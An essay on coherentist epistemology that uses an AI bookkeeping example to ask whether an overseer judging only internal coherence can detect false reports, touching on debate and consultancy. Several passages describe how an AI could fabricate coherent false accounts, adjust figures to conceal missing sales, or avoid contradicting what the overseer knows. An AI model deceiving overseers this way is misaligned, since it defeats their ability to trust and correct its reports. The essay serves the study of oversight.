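# Can an overseer who judges only internal coherence stay connected to the world?

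## What does it mean to judge by coherence alone?

Coherentism is the view in epistemology that a belief is justified by its place in a coherent system of beliefs, roughly one whose members are consistent, support one another and help to explain one another. Foundationalists hold instead that justification ends in beliefs supported by something other than further beliefs, usually said to be sense experience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* describes coherentism as a minority position, widely accepted probably only in moral philosophy, although its defenders have included F. H. Bradley, Otto Neurath and W. V. Quine.

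The theory has a practical counterpart in the supervision of AI. Suppose a bakery has an AI system prepare its accounts for the year. The system reads the invoices, bank records and payroll, and writes a report with figures for revenue, flour, wages and debts, plus notes on unusual items. Researchers already test models on this kind of work. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* describes AccountingBench, a test in which Penrose Labs had language models close the books of a real software company. In the bakery's case, an overseer, the person or model that decides whether to accept an AI system's output, receives the report but cannot see the invoices. She can establish that the columns add up and that the notes agree with the tables, but it is hard to say what she learns from this about the bakery.

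### Truth and justification

Philosophers use "coherence theory" for two different things. A coherence theory of truth holds that a proposition is true if and only if it coheres with some specified set of propositions. Its main competitor, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, is the correspondence theory, which holds that the truth of a proposition depends on objective features of the world. A coherence theory of justification, or coherentism, is an account of when a person has good enough reason to believe something. Most modern coherentists reject the coherence theory of truth. False propositions can cohere with one another, as "I am a coffee cup" does with "I am not a human", "I am in the kitchen cupboard" and "I weigh 7 ounces".

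The overseer has a problem only if a report can be coherent and still false. She wants to know whether customers actually paid the bakery what the report states. Someone who equated truth with coherence in the long run would not face this problem. Laurence BonJour, the American philosopher who gave coherentism its best-known modern form, thought that this solution begged the question, and he kept to a correspondence theory of truth.

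Brand Blanshard argued in 1939 that if truth is correspondence, coherence cannot be the test of truth, because nothing guarantees that a perfectly coherent set of beliefs matches reality. Since he held that coherence is the test, he concluded that truth cannot be correspondence. Nicholas Rescher replied, rightly, it seems, that this argument requires coherence to be an infallible test, while a theory of justification needs only a good but fallible one.

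Nearly everyone accepts that a justified belief can be false. A physicist in the late 1700s who understood Newton's theory, and knew that all his colleagues accepted it, was justified in believing it, even though Einstein later showed it was wrong. So one coherent but false set of accounts would not refute coherentism, but discovering that coherence gives no reason to expect truth would damage it.

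### The regress of reasons

Coherentism owes much of its appeal to an old puzzle. Suppose someone believes that tomorrow is Wednesday because today is Tuesday and Wednesday follows Tuesday. These reasons support her belief only if she is justified in believing them too, so she needs reasons for them, and then reasons for those. A set of accounts has the same structure. The profit figure rests on revenue and costs, revenue rests on monthly sales totals, and each total rests on the entries beneath it.

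BonJour (1978), in *Can Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?*, distinguished four ways a chain of justification could turn out. It could stop at a belief that nobody has any reason to hold, which would make every belief that rests on it arbitrary. It could go on forever, which would seem to require an ordinary person to hold infinitely many beliefs. It could loop back to an earlier premise, so that a belief would have to be justified before it could be justified. Or it could stop at a belief that is justified without being inferred from other empirical beliefs. Foundationalists accept the last option because they reject the other three, and they call the beliefs where such chains stop basic beliefs. Basic beliefs need not be certain. Strong foundationalism holds that they are justified well enough by themselves to count as knowledge if true. Weak foundationalism holds that they begin with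 only a little credibility and that coherence among them has to supply the rest.

The foundationalist still has to explain what is special about the beliefs where the chain of reasons stops. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* recounts Peter Klein's version of this challenge. Fred rests an argument on a basic belief, and Doris asks him whether beliefs of that sort are likely to be true. If he says yes, he needs a reason, and the chain continues. If he has no answer, the belief looks arbitrary.

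BonJour worked out the coherentist alternative in his book *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985). Most coherentists agree that circular arguments justify nothing, however large the circle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Justification* (2003). They reject the assumption that justification runs along a chain of beliefs. On BonJour's holistic view, whole systems of beliefs are justified first, and a single belief is justified because it belongs to a justified system. Hauptli (2013), in *Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 5*, sets out the steps: a belief can be inferred from other beliefs, the system containing them all is coherent, the system is therefore justified, and so the belief is justified as a member of it. In everyday conversation reasons still look like chains, since people soon reach a premise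 that nobody present disputes. Mutual support replaces the chain only when someone asks about the justification of all her beliefs at once.

Critics doubt that this removes the circularity. A system coheres because its members support one another, so each member still partly supports itself. Coherentists often reply that the bricks of an arch also lean on one another, and that calling mutual support circular merely assumes that support must run in one direction. That reply is fair as far as it goes, but an arch also stands on the ground, and the comparison doesn't explain what the ground would be for a system of beliefs. BonJour himself eventually gave up the theory, as the philosopher Susan Haack notes.

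Many people who are not coherentists give coherence a role in justification. They may think that incoherent beliefs are never justified, or that coherence strengthens beliefs that have some independent support. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy doesn't count either view as coherentism. The claim that coherence suffices is much stronger: coherence alone creates justification where there was none. An overseer who accepts the bakery's accounts only because they cohere is implicitly relying on that claim.

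### What makes a system coherent

Consistency is the least that coherence requires, and it is far too little. The beliefs that Joan is sitting, that 2 + 2 = 4 and that tomorrow is Wednesday do not conflict, but they lend each other no support either. In 1934 A. C. Ewing went to the opposite extreme and required every belief in a coherent set to follow logically from the rest. Erik Olsson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, tries this out on three claims about a robbery: John was at the scene, he owns a gun of the type the robber used, and he paid a large sum into his bank account the next day. The three plainly hang together, yet none of them follows from the other two. BonJour settled on five criteria that ask for more than consistency and less than proof. In plain words, and with the bakery's report as the system:

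1. The system must be logically consistent. A report that values the closing stock at £40,000 on one page and £55,000 on another fails.
2. Its claims should not make one another improbable. Logic permits bread sales to double while flour use stays flat, but each figure counts against the other.
3. Coherence grows with the number and strength of the inferences that lead from one claim to another. Flour bought, loaves sold and cash banked should each allow a rough estimate of the other two.
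4. Coherence falls if the system breaks up into blocks that have little bearing on each other, as when the payroll pages could belong to any firm in the country.
5. Coherence falls with every unexplained anomaly, such as a £12,000 payment to a supplier who appears nowhere else.

Explanation matters a good deal to BonJour, but he did not think that every useful link explains something. If a mouse sits three feet from a four-foot pole with an owl on top, Pythagoras' theorem gives the distance from owl to mouse as five feet without explaining why the owl is there. Similarly, much of the arithmetic in a set of accounts connects the figures tightly without explaining them, and the reasons for the figures are given in the notes.

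BonJour gave no rule for weighing the criteria on his list against one another, so two reports can each be more coherent in some respect, with no way to settle which is more coherent overall. Olsson also observes that bigger systems tend to have more internal links, and he suggests dividing the number of links by the number of beliefs. That would at least keep a two-hundred-page report from being rated above a ten-page one just because it is longer.

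Consistency can also take a very long time to check. Hauptli quotes Alvin Goldman, who cites Christopher Cherniak's calculation that an ideal computer would need twenty billion years to test 138 independent propositions for consistency by brute force, using a truth table. Sums are far easier to check than logic in general, but an overseer with a long report full of notes and forecasts can mostly just spot-check its coherence.

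None of the five criteria mentions anything outside the system. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, makes the same point about language models' explanations. By his definition, coherence can be assessed without reference to external reality, but grounding, meaning an explanation's match with the facts, cannot. He tested models in only two domains, compiler optimisation and the tuning of training settings. Their explanations were coherent in both, but in one domain the models often acted successfully while misidentifying why their actions worked, and in the other they frequently diagnosed a problem correctly and then failed to fix it.

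### Supervising a system that knows more than its judge

A language model gets its broad knowledge from pretraining, in which developers run large amounts of text through a neural network and adjust the strengths of its connections until it predicts text well. Post-training then refines the model, often using labels, which are judgments attached to examples, such as that an answer is correct or that one summary is better than another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which developers reward a model for outputs that people prefer. This method depends on people being able to tell good outputs from bad. If the bakery's overseer approves a false report because it reads well, and her approval becomes a label, training rewards the system for producing reports that read well.

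In scalable oversight, a weaker overseer supervises a more capable AI system. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. In consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced in 2023 as a baseline, one system argues for one answer and the judge questions that system. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. The judge's verdict can also be used to train models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate and consultancy as sources of reward labels for a model stronger than its judge.

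Debate resembles coherentism in what the judge can examine. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes debate as having a human judge who "assesses arguments rather than the underlying task". If two AI systems disputed the bakery's revenue, the overseer would have only their arguments to go on unless one of them could show her an invoice.

### Three overseers

Critics of coherentism raise two objections. The isolation objection is that coherence is a relation among beliefs, so it gives no assurance of contact with the world. The alternative-systems objection is that incompatible systems can be equally coherent, so coherence gives no way to choose between them. How strongly each objection applies to an overseer depends on what the overseer has besides the report. The word "coherence" tends to obscure this, because a coherent report may be one that fits together internally or one that fits with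 everything the overseer already believes.

The first case is a text-only overseer, who has only the report and the AI's replies to her questions. She can read and do sums, but she has no opinions about bakeries, flour prices or the honesty of AI systems, so she can only apply the criteria of coherence to the report itself. No real judge is quite like this. Even a language model brings expectations from its pretraining, though a human comes close when the subject is far outside her expertise. BonJour's criteria are for a person's own system of beliefs, so strictly speaking the overseer isn't following his advice when she applies them to a document that something else wrote.

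An informed overseer has the same report and her own background beliefs. She knows roughly what a loaf costs to make, remembers that flour prices rose last spring, and has heard that AI systems sometimes invent figures. A report with flawless arithmetic and a profit margin of 60 per cent would seem absurd to her. She is the closest match to the believer described in the philosophical theory, since coherentists normally measure coherence against everything a person believes. Some versions use a society's common knowledge instead, and others could include her experiences as well as her beliefs. Her background beliefs complicate experiments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) treats accounting for them before the debate as essential, because a judge who ends up with the right answer may have known it all along.

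A checking overseer can also ring a customer, ask the bank for a statement or pull an invoice from the files. The results of these outside checks depend on the facts themselves, not on what the AI says. A scan of an invoice supplied by the AI counts only as more text unless she can authenticate it independently. Zhang and colleagues set a stricter condition, counting a check as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim however the AI answers. An invoice can meet this condition if the overseer picks it at random from genuine files, but not if the AI picks it for her. Questions that only ask for clarification may help her decide where to look, but the answers are not evidence in themselves.

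A coherentist can reply that the overseer also takes in the bank statement as a belief, which she must fit with her other beliefs. On this view, the checking overseer is only an informed overseer with newer information. Much of the dispute is about whether this reply harmlessly redescribes the check or tacitly accepts foundationalism.

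## Why might a perfectly coherent account be false?

### The bishop and the fairy tale

The objection that a coherent account may be false was originally aimed at a theory of truth. Russell (1907) raised it against the idealist philosopher Harold Joachim, who held in *The Nature of Truth* (1906) that only the whole system of truth is wholly true and any single statement is only partly true. For Joachim, people are in error when they claim that a partial truth is true without qualification. Russell's example was William Stubbs, a respectable Victorian historian and bishop. On Joachim's view, someone who correctly says with full confidence that Stubbs wore episcopal gaiters is in error, while an idealist who falsely says that Stubbs was hanged for murder is not, as long as he remembers that all such statements are only partly true. A jury that accepted this theory therefore could not tell a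 right verdict from a wrong one.

A defender of Joachim could answer that the hanging of Bishop Stubbs clashes with known facts, and so has no place in the coherent whole. In the version he reprinted in *Philosophical Essays* (1910), Russell points out that this answer relies on facts that are already true in the ordinary sense. Without them, someone could build a system of falsehoods in which Stubbs hangs, and it might be as coherent as the truth, much as a good novel might. Joachim thought that there could be only one complete and self-contained experience, and so only one such system. But people can also imagine the hanging, as they imagine the events of a novel, and that is an experience of a kind. Joachim can exclude it only if "experience" means finding out that particular statements are true, and his theory can't use that definition because it presupposes the ordinary sense of truth.

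Russell's argument is about what truth is, which he distinguished from the question of a criterion of truth. He compared a criterion to a trademark, which assures a buyer that a certain firm made an article, although having the trademark is not the same as coming from the firm. The bishop example does not rule out coherence as a good criterion of truth. Russell was attacking Joachim, but Candlish and Damnjanovic argue that neither Joachim nor the other idealists usually accused of holding a coherence theory of truth held one, and that the name seems to have come from Russell.

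Some members of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers who wanted to put knowledge on a scientific footing, regarded even the records of observation, which they called protocol statements, as hypotheses that science may later reject. Otto Neurath was the leading proponent of this view. Moritz Schlick, another member, objected in *The Foundation of Knowledge* (1934) that if every statement is open to revision, we can judge statements only by whether they agree with one another. A fairy tale without contradictions would then be as acceptable as a work of history or a chemistry textbook. Schlick first set his tale on a distant star, where no observation could conflict with it, but he then dropped this condition because the storyteller could just as well demand that everyone else's statements be changed to fit the tale. He also argued that when statements conflict, people can restore consistency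 by dropping different ones, and each choice gives them a different consistent system.

By "agreement" Schlick meant only the absence of contradiction, which is much less than BonJour requires. A consistent fairy tale may explain nothing and consist of unrelated episodes, so Russell's good novel is the better counterexample. Schlick's target is also less clear than Russell's. He attacks a coherence theory of truth, but he wants a criterion for deciding which statements to accept, and that is close to a question about justification.

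Neurath rejected Schlick's position as metaphysics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Otto Neurath*, he held that people can compare statements only with other statements, never with "reality". Schlick thought he could check his guidebook by standing in front of a cathedral and counting the spires, and *Hidden Agendas Knowledge and Verification* mentions the allegation that Neurath, Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel considered even that metaphysical. Neurath accepted that scientists who are told that lions in Africa sing only in major chords can either discard the statement or keep it and change the rest of their system to fit. But he compared scientists to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea, and he thought the claims and standards they inherit are enough, in practice, to keep them from choosing arbitrarily. On this view, they reject a coherent fairy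 tale because it was never part of the system they inherited.

Schlick and Neurath were closer than their quarrel suggests. Schlick argued that our confidence in a statement depends on its origin. Neurath's model protocol records the observer, time and place of an observation, so that colleagues can ask whether Otto was hallucinating at 3:15. But a record of a statement's origin is another statement, and anyone can write one, including the bakery's AI system. On this point Schlick has the better case, although his remedy was weak. He rested knowledge on momentary affirmations such as "blue here now", which by his own account do not occur within science.

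### Cut off from the world

Once coherentists gave up the coherence theory of truth, Russell's bishop no longer touched them directly. Critics restated the complaint as one about justification, and BonJour himself put it forcefully in 1985. If coherence is all that justifies beliefs, he wrote, a justified system might be "utterly out of contact with the world that it purports to describe". This is the isolation objection, and as an argument it runs:

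1. Coherence depends only on how the beliefs in a system relate to one another.
2. Beliefs can relate to one another in the right way without having any contact with the world they describe.
3. Beliefs that have no contact with the world they describe are not justified.
4. So coherence is not enough to justify beliefs about the world.

The argument is valid, so coherentists have to reject a premise to keep their view. They can reject premise 1 by denying that coherence is a relation among beliefs only and counting experiences as part of the system too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the restriction to beliefs an accident of the theory's history. If it looks to someone as if it is raining, that experience has a content that a belief about the weather can fit or fail to fit. Donald Davidson rejected premise 2 because he thought nobody could have beliefs at all unless most of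 them were true.

BonJour qualified the theory rather than dispute the premises. He required a justified system to contain beliefs that arise spontaneously, as perceptual beliefs do, and to count them as reliable. Bender (1996), in *Coherentism*, asks why a believer could not adopt the same rule for spontaneous wishful thinking. He thinks that would be plainly ad hoc, but that it is hard to show why BonJour's requirement is not. Even a novel can meet BonJour's requirement, since its narrator can have excellent eyesight and trust it completely.

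Premise 3 is open to doubt. Suppose a demon feeds a person false experiences that she can't tell from real ones. Almost all her beliefs are false, but many philosophers find it odd to call them unjustified, since for all we can tell we are in her position. Anyone who agrees must accept that beliefs can be justified without contact with the world. *The Isolation Objection to Coherence Theories of Justification* attributes the whole difficulty to internalism, roughly the view that justification depends only on what is in a person's mind. If that is right, internalist foundationalists face the objection too, because the demon can supply the experiences on which they base justification.

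This is a respectable defence of coherentism as a theory of justification, but it doesn't help the bakery's overseer, because she might be blameless in approving accounts that are false.

### The climber at the opera

Alvin Plantinga's chapter *Coherentism*, from *Warrant: The Current Debate* (1993), contains an example that philosophers often treat as another case of isolation, though it raises a separate problem. Ric is sitting on a ledge in the Grand Tetons. He believes that Cascade Canyon is down to his left and that a hawk is gliding 200 feet below him, and his beliefs are coherent. Then a burst of cosmic radiation damages his brain and fixes his beliefs as they are. His partner later takes him to *La Traviata* in Jackson. Ric hears the music as everyone else does, but he still believes that he is on the ledge watching the hawk.

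Ric's beliefs have not changed, so if coherence depends only on beliefs, they are as coherent as before. If coherence is also enough for justification, they are just as justified. Plantinga thinks they have little or no warrant, his term for the quality that, in sufficient amount, turns true belief into knowledge. He allows that Ric may have violated no intellectual duty, but objects that Ric's beliefs no longer respond to his experience. This is an input objection, because experience can change completely while the coherent system stays the same. It differs from the isolation objection because the demon's victim would pass Plantinga's test, since her beliefs follow her experience perfectly even though that experience is disconnected from the world.

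Plantinga also uses a real patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who had lost thirty years of memories. In 1975, at the age of 49, the patient believed that he was 19 and that it was 1945. Bookkeeping can go wrong in a similar way. If the bakery's AI lost access to the invoices in June and went on projecting from the first half of the year, the December report might be entirely coherent even if it was wrong.

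Coherentists have two replies to the example. They can count Ric's experiences as part of his system, which his experience of the soprano then makes incoherent. Or they can deny that a mismatch with experience destroys justification, as Krag (2015) does in *Coherentism and Belief Fixation*. Krag describes a truck driver who sees at five in the morning that it is pitch black, then stops paying attention. At 5:05 the sky is slightly lighter, but he still believes it is pitch black. Hardly anyone would say that his belief is already unjustified, so a small mismatch must be compatible with justification. If he still believed it five hours later, with the sun in the sky, he would not be justified. But Krag argues that Plantinga has to show that the mismatch itself, rather than something else about the case, removes the justification. The driver presumably knows that nights end, so his belief conflicts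 with his other beliefs. That explanation won't work for Ric, however, because his beliefs about the time have frozen along with the rest.

Krag finds it intuitive that Ric's beliefs are still justified to a fair degree, and the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig also argues that Plantinga has not refuted coherentism. They may be right about the word "justified". But Ric would describe his surroundings the same way on the ledge, at the opera or in a hospital bed, so his partner could never find out where they were by asking him.

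### Thirty-two million ledgers

Isolation and frozen beliefs would be problems even if only one coherent account of the world were possible. The alternative-systems objection starts from the thought that there are many:

1. For every coherent account there is an equally coherent one that contradicts it.
2. A justified account is probably true.
3. Two accounts that contradict each other cannot both be probably true.
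4. So coherence is not enough to justify an account.

Premise 3 holds because the probabilities of two incompatible accounts cannot add up to more than one. A coherentist therefore has to deny either that the rivals exist or that a justified account is probably true. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats the second option as a serious one. According to its entry, there is no reason why only one system of beliefs should be justified, and the plurality is "a pleasantly realistic consequence" of any adequate theory. Two detectives with different evidence may each be justified in suspecting a different man. The bakery's overseer, by contrast, has a single report and has to decide whether to sign it.

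A small calculation gives an idea of how many rivals there can be. Suppose the bakery sells eight product lines, and that the overseer knows from the bank that sales came to £36,000. The report gives a figure for each line in whole thousands, with zero allowed. To count the ledgers that fit, imagine 36 coins in a row, divided into eight groups by seven pencils. The coins and pencils take up 43 places, and each choice of seven places for the pencils gives a different ledger. The number of choices is

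C(43, 7) = 32,224,114.

Only one of these ledgers is true. Suppose its entries are 5, 2, 8, 1, 6, 3, 7 and 4, and the overseer looks up the real sales figures one line at a time.

| Entries she has seen | Ledgers that still fit |
|---|---|
| none | 32,224,114 |
| 5 | 2,324,784 |
| 5, 2 | 278,256 |
| 5, 2, 8 | 12,650 |
| 5, 2, 8, 1 | 1,771 |
| 5, 2, 8, 1, 6 | 120 |
| 5, 2, 8, 1, 6, 3 | 12 |
| 5, 2, 8, 1, 6, 3, 7 | 1 |

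How many ledgers a single look rules out depends on what she finds. An entry of 0 would have left 5,245,786 possible ledgers, and an entry of 36 would have left one. Rereading the report rules out none. She learns only which of the 32,224,114 ledgers the AI wrote down, and that ledger will add up to 36 however often she checks it. If the AI had also supplied the total, she would have no independent figure to check the entries against.

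Millions of other ledgers fit the total, but they aren't necessarily as likely as the one the AI wrote down. If she had good reason to think the AI honest and careful, she might be almost certain that its ledger was the true one, but she couldn't get that reason from the sum.

Whether extra detail in a report reduces the number of rivals depends on what the detail is tied to. Suppose the report also lists flour, wages and packaging for each line, each at a fixed proportion of sales. It now has 32 figures instead of eight and far more links between them, so it does better on BonJour's criterion about inferential connections. But 32,224,114 reports still fit, because every possible sales ledger has its own matching columns. The overseer's background knowledge does reduce the number. If she is sure that no line sold more than £10,000, 8,546,386 ledgers remain, about a quarter.

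### Rare by accident, easy on purpose

Real bodies of belief are much richer than a ledger, and it is fair to doubt that equally coherent rivals to them actually exist. Nobody has written out a complete alternative to modern chemistry in which water is an element and all the experiments still make sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that fitting an arbitrary belief into a coherent system might take vast changes elsewhere, and that people can't usually change their beliefs at will. Neurath's remarks about inherited constraints also support this doubt. Schlick thought defenders of coherence had considered only the statements that actually occur in science, which already come from observation. If he was right, the scarcity of rivals to science is partly a result of contact with the world, so a coherentist can't use it to show that contact is unnecessary.

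However detailed a report is, many false versions of it would be just as coherent to an overseer who sees only the text. Swapping the names of two product lines throughout the true ledger, so that rye bread's figures belong to white bread and vice versa, preserves every total and every link between the columns. Eight different figures can be assigned to the eight lines in 40,320 ways, and only one is right. An informed overseer would reject many of these versions, perhaps because she knows that white bread outsells rye, but she would be relying on her knowledge of bread rather than on the report's coherence.

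How a false report comes about also matters. If a clerk gets one entry wrong, the entries won't add up to a total obtained from elsewhere. If he gets two wrong, each by a whole number of thousands from £1,000 to £5,000 in either direction, and all ten possible errors are equally likely, the mistakes cancel out one time in ten. Further independent totals would catch more of his errors. Coherence is therefore quite good evidence against carelessness, which is probably why people trust it as much as they do.

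The same test is nearly worthless against an author who wants the report to cohere. To hide £3,000 of missing rye sales, the author can add £3,000 to white bread sales and adjust the flour figures to match. In a long document, one false figure may require changes to hundreds of others. This is tedious for a human forger and gives him many chances to make a mistake, but a capable AI system could make the changes quickly. A system could also produce a coherent but false report without intending to deceive anyone. If it drafts a hundred reports and submits the one with the fewest contradictions, it is selecting for coherence, whether or not that draft is the most accurate. Researchers have proved a similar result about language models, showing that arbitrary features of a text can pass a consistency test.

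The alternative-systems objection claims that every coherent account has an equally coherent rival. A weaker claim is enough to raise the problem for an overseer, namely that whoever wrote the report she is reading could have written a false one that was just as coherent. A capable AI could quite likely do this, though a careless clerk probably couldn't, and she can't tell from the report's coherence which kind of writer produced it. Schlick made much the same point about jokes and statements meant to deceive. He thought nobody could distinguish them from serious statements without asking where they came from.

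An AI that invents a report still has to make it consistent both internally and with what the overseer knows. If the AI can tell what she knows, it can avoid contradicting it. Otherwise, every invented detail carries some risk. For example, she may have bought a rye loaf herself on a day when the report lists none for sale.

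## Can coherentists let observation in without giving up their view?

When an overseer sees a rye loaf on the bakery's shelf, she believes it is there without inferring it. A foundationalist can say that her experience justifies the belief, but a coherentist who thinks that only beliefs can justify beliefs cannot. Still, the coherentist would be foolish to treat what she saw as no better than a hunch. In *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge*, BonJour tried to explain in coherentist terms how observation contributes to justification, but he later joined the critics of that attempt.

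### The red book on the desk

BonJour separates how a person comes to have a belief from what justifies it. He calls a belief cognitively spontaneous if she doesn't arrive at it by inference and it seems to come to her from outside. Such a belief may still need an inference to justify it. Suppose she glances at a desk and finds herself believing that there is a red book on it. Hauptli (2013), in *Supplement to Hauptli's Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge*, sets out the argument that BonJour thinks would justify her. Slightly shortened, it runs:

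1. I have a spontaneous visual belief, of a certain kind, that there is a red book on the desk.
2. Conditions are suitable: the light is good, for instance, and I have not taken any drugs that cause hallucinations.
3. Spontaneous beliefs of this kind, in these conditions, are very likely to be true.
4. So there is probably a red book on the desk.

BonJour took the basic idea from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. The world causes an observer's belief, but only the rest of her beliefs can justify it, partly by appeal to how it arose. This justification can fail even when the belief is spontaneous. If she believes that a passing car was a Lotus, it fails because such beliefs are too specialised to be reliable. If she believes that a figure far down the road is a friend, it fails because the distance is too great. When it succeeds, it does so whatever the belief is about, so an observation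 can contradict anything else she believes. The absence of a belief can also be evidence. If she looks at the desk and no belief in a blue book arises, she has reason to think that there isn't one there.

Each premise needs support from the observer's other beliefs. The third is a generalisation about human observers, and she supports it as she would any scientific law. Her other beliefs about her surroundings support the second. The first is harder, because she has to know that she has the belief and that she didn't infer it. The belief's detail helps show that she didn't infer it. A chemist may predict a milky-white precipitate, but she couldn't have inferred the particular shade she sees or the particular swirls in which it settles from what she believed beforehand.

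She also needs to know what the rest of her system contains, or she cannot tell what coheres with it. BonJour handles this with the Doxastic Presumption, the assumption that her picture of her own beliefs is approximately correct. He doesn't argue for it. In his view, nobody can ask whether her beliefs are justified without assuming roughly which beliefs she has. Hauptli notes that BonJour admitted a coherentist has no answer to a sceptic who doubts this assumption.

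A coherentist could make use of observation in this way, but someone might still keep her beliefs coherent by ignoring her senses. BonJour therefore added the Observation Requirement. A system of beliefs is a candidate for justification only if it contains laws that attribute a high degree of reliability to a reasonable variety of spontaneous beliefs, including the introspective beliefs needed to recognise the others.

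### Truth, chance and the demon

Even with this requirement, a false system might be coherent on any given day. BonJour's main argument is about what happens over time. Hauptli (2013), in *Lectures on Bonjour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 8*, gives its steps:

1. New observations constantly threaten to upset a system of beliefs. If the system nevertheless stays coherent and stable over the long run, something must explain this.
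2. The best explanation is that the situations she seems to observe are causing her observational beliefs, and that the system as a whole roughly matches the world.
3. So such a system is likely to match the world, and more likely the longer the run and the greater the coherence.

BonJour thought this also answered the alternative-systems objection. Anyone can invent a coherent rival system without observing anything, but it would also have to remain coherent as observations came in, and he doubted that more than one system would.

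The second step depends on ruling out other explanations. Chance is a poor one, since random observations would be unlikely to keep fitting together for years. Another is that the world causes her observations but her picture of it is distorted, which BonJour considered unlikely in the long run. The philosopher Marshall Swain objected that people with unscientific or religious outlooks are a clear problem for this claim, and some mistaken outlooks have indeed lasted for centuries.

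The hardest case is the deceiving demon. Let E be the long coherent run, M the hypothesis that her system matches the world, and D the hypothesis that a demon is deceiving her. By Bayes' theorem,

P(M | E) / P(D | E) = [P(E | M) / P(E | D)] × [P(M) / P(D)].

The first fraction on the right compares how well the two hypotheses predict the coherent run, and the second compares how probable they were beforehand. If D means only that some demon is causing her beliefs, it predicts the run badly, because a demon could send her anything. But a sceptic can add that this demon wants her to have a stable and coherent picture. D then predicts the run at least as well as M does, so the first fraction no longer favours M.

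BonJour replied that the addition makes D less probable to begin with. If only one demon in a thousand would want such a thing, specifying that the demon is of this sort makes E a thousand times more probable given D but D itself a thousand times less probable, so the sceptic gains nothing. This is a good reply, but as BonJour saw, it also applies to M. A world could cause beliefs in countless ways, and very few of them would produce accurate beliefs. He conceded that M is very improbable before any evidence, and argued only that it is less improbable than the elaborated D. One of his reasons was that evolution can explain how creatures with accurate perceptions come to exist, and that this explanation arises naturally from M.

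William Alston answered that it would be "child's play" to supply the demon with a history that explains his tastes. The evolutionary story seems better only because people have evidence for it, and they got that evidence through their senses, whose reliability is in question. Alston seems to be right, because BonJour has to compare the probabilities of a demon and an ordinary world without using any experience, and there is no agreed way to do that. BonJour's argument also relies on the principle that the best explanation tends to be true, which he doesn't defend separately.

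In *BonJourian Coherentism*, from the Gifford Lectures, Plantinga adds that it is not enough for M to be more probable than each of its rivals. If M has a probability of 20 per cent and sixteen deceiver hypotheses have 5 per cent each, M is four times as probable as any of them but still probably false. He also objects that the argument is circular. It relies on her belief that her beliefs have been coherent for years, which is itself an empirical belief about the past. She must be justified in holding that belief before she can use the argument, yet the argument is supposed to justify her empirical beliefs. Plantinga makes a similar complaint about the Doxastic Presumption. Her beliefs about what she believes must be justified as well as true, and BonJour doesn't explain how they could be justified.

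### Real input and counterfeit input

The long-run argument works only if observations really are coming in, and the Observation Requirement may not guarantee that they are. Haack (1992), in *Coherentism Discomposed*, pointed out that the requirement has two readings. The first is that a person must believe that she has spontaneous beliefs and that they are generally reliable, which is consistent with coherentism but doesn't guarantee input. The second is that she must actually have them. This does guarantee input, but then justification no longer depends only on relations among beliefs. Haack noticed that BonJour moved from the first reading to the second. He introduced the requirement as guaranteeing "at least apparent input from the world", but dropped the words "at least apparent" in the long-run argument.

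In 1985, BonJour answered that a system counts only if someone actually holds and applies it, and that nobody could live by an invented one for long. If someone's invented system implied that she would see an elephant whenever she opened the kitchen door, she would open the door and no such belief would arise. This is sensible as a claim about real people, but BonJour (1997), in *Haack on Justification and Experience*, conceded that it assumes she can simply be aware of which beliefs arise in her and how. A coherentist can't assume this, because on his theory her belief that an observation has occurred is just another belief, which she can test only by its coherence with the rest. An invented system can contain such beliefs too. BonJour concluded that no coherentist theory, "no matter how many clever bells and whistles" it has, can guarantee input.

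By the time he wrote his textbook *Epistemology*, BonJour had gone back to foundationalism. He argues there that having a conscious experience includes being aware of its content. Someone who has a green triangular patch in her visual field is aware of the patch simply by having the experience. This awareness is not a claim, so it needs no justification, but she can compare it with her belief that she is experiencing a green patch and see that they agree. She may still describe the patch wrongly if she isn't paying attention. Her beliefs about her own experience can then serve as a foundation, but she needs a further argument to justify beliefs about physical objects such as books and desks.

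BonJour also considers a way to save the coherentist theory. An externalist, who thinks that facts a person has no access to can help justify her beliefs, could require real input and nothing more. BonJour replies that an externalist would have no reason to be a coherentist, because an externalist foundationalism would be simpler.

### Other ways to give some claims a head start

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most influential coherentists, like BonJour, give some beliefs a special role to avoid the isolation and alternative-systems objections. C. I. Lewis started from what he called "supposed facts asserted", such as the reports of witnesses or of memory. He thought each needs some initial credibility, meaning that the report by itself makes its content at least slightly more probable. BonJour denied this, and the two positions lead to different conclusions about what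 agreement between witnesses can prove.

Nicholas Rescher began with truth-candidates, which are claims that have something in their favour but may contradict one another. Suppose someone tells the overseer that the bakery was closed on Monday, that the till recorded sales on Monday, and that the till records sales only when the bakery is open. Any two of these claims can be true together, but not all three. Rescher's method is to find the largest consistent sets of candidates, here the three pairs, and accept the most plausible one. Coherence in BonJour's sense plays little part, because the choice depends on whatever makes one pair more plausible than another.

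Keith Lehrer holds that a person is justified in accepting a claim if she can meet every objection an imaginative critic might raise. If she claims to see a tree, the critic may suggest that she is hallucinating, or that she can't tell whether she is. She meets an objection when what she already accepts makes her claim more reasonable than the critic's. This test is demanding, but she answers only from what she already accepts, so passing it doesn't guarantee that she has taken in anything from the world.

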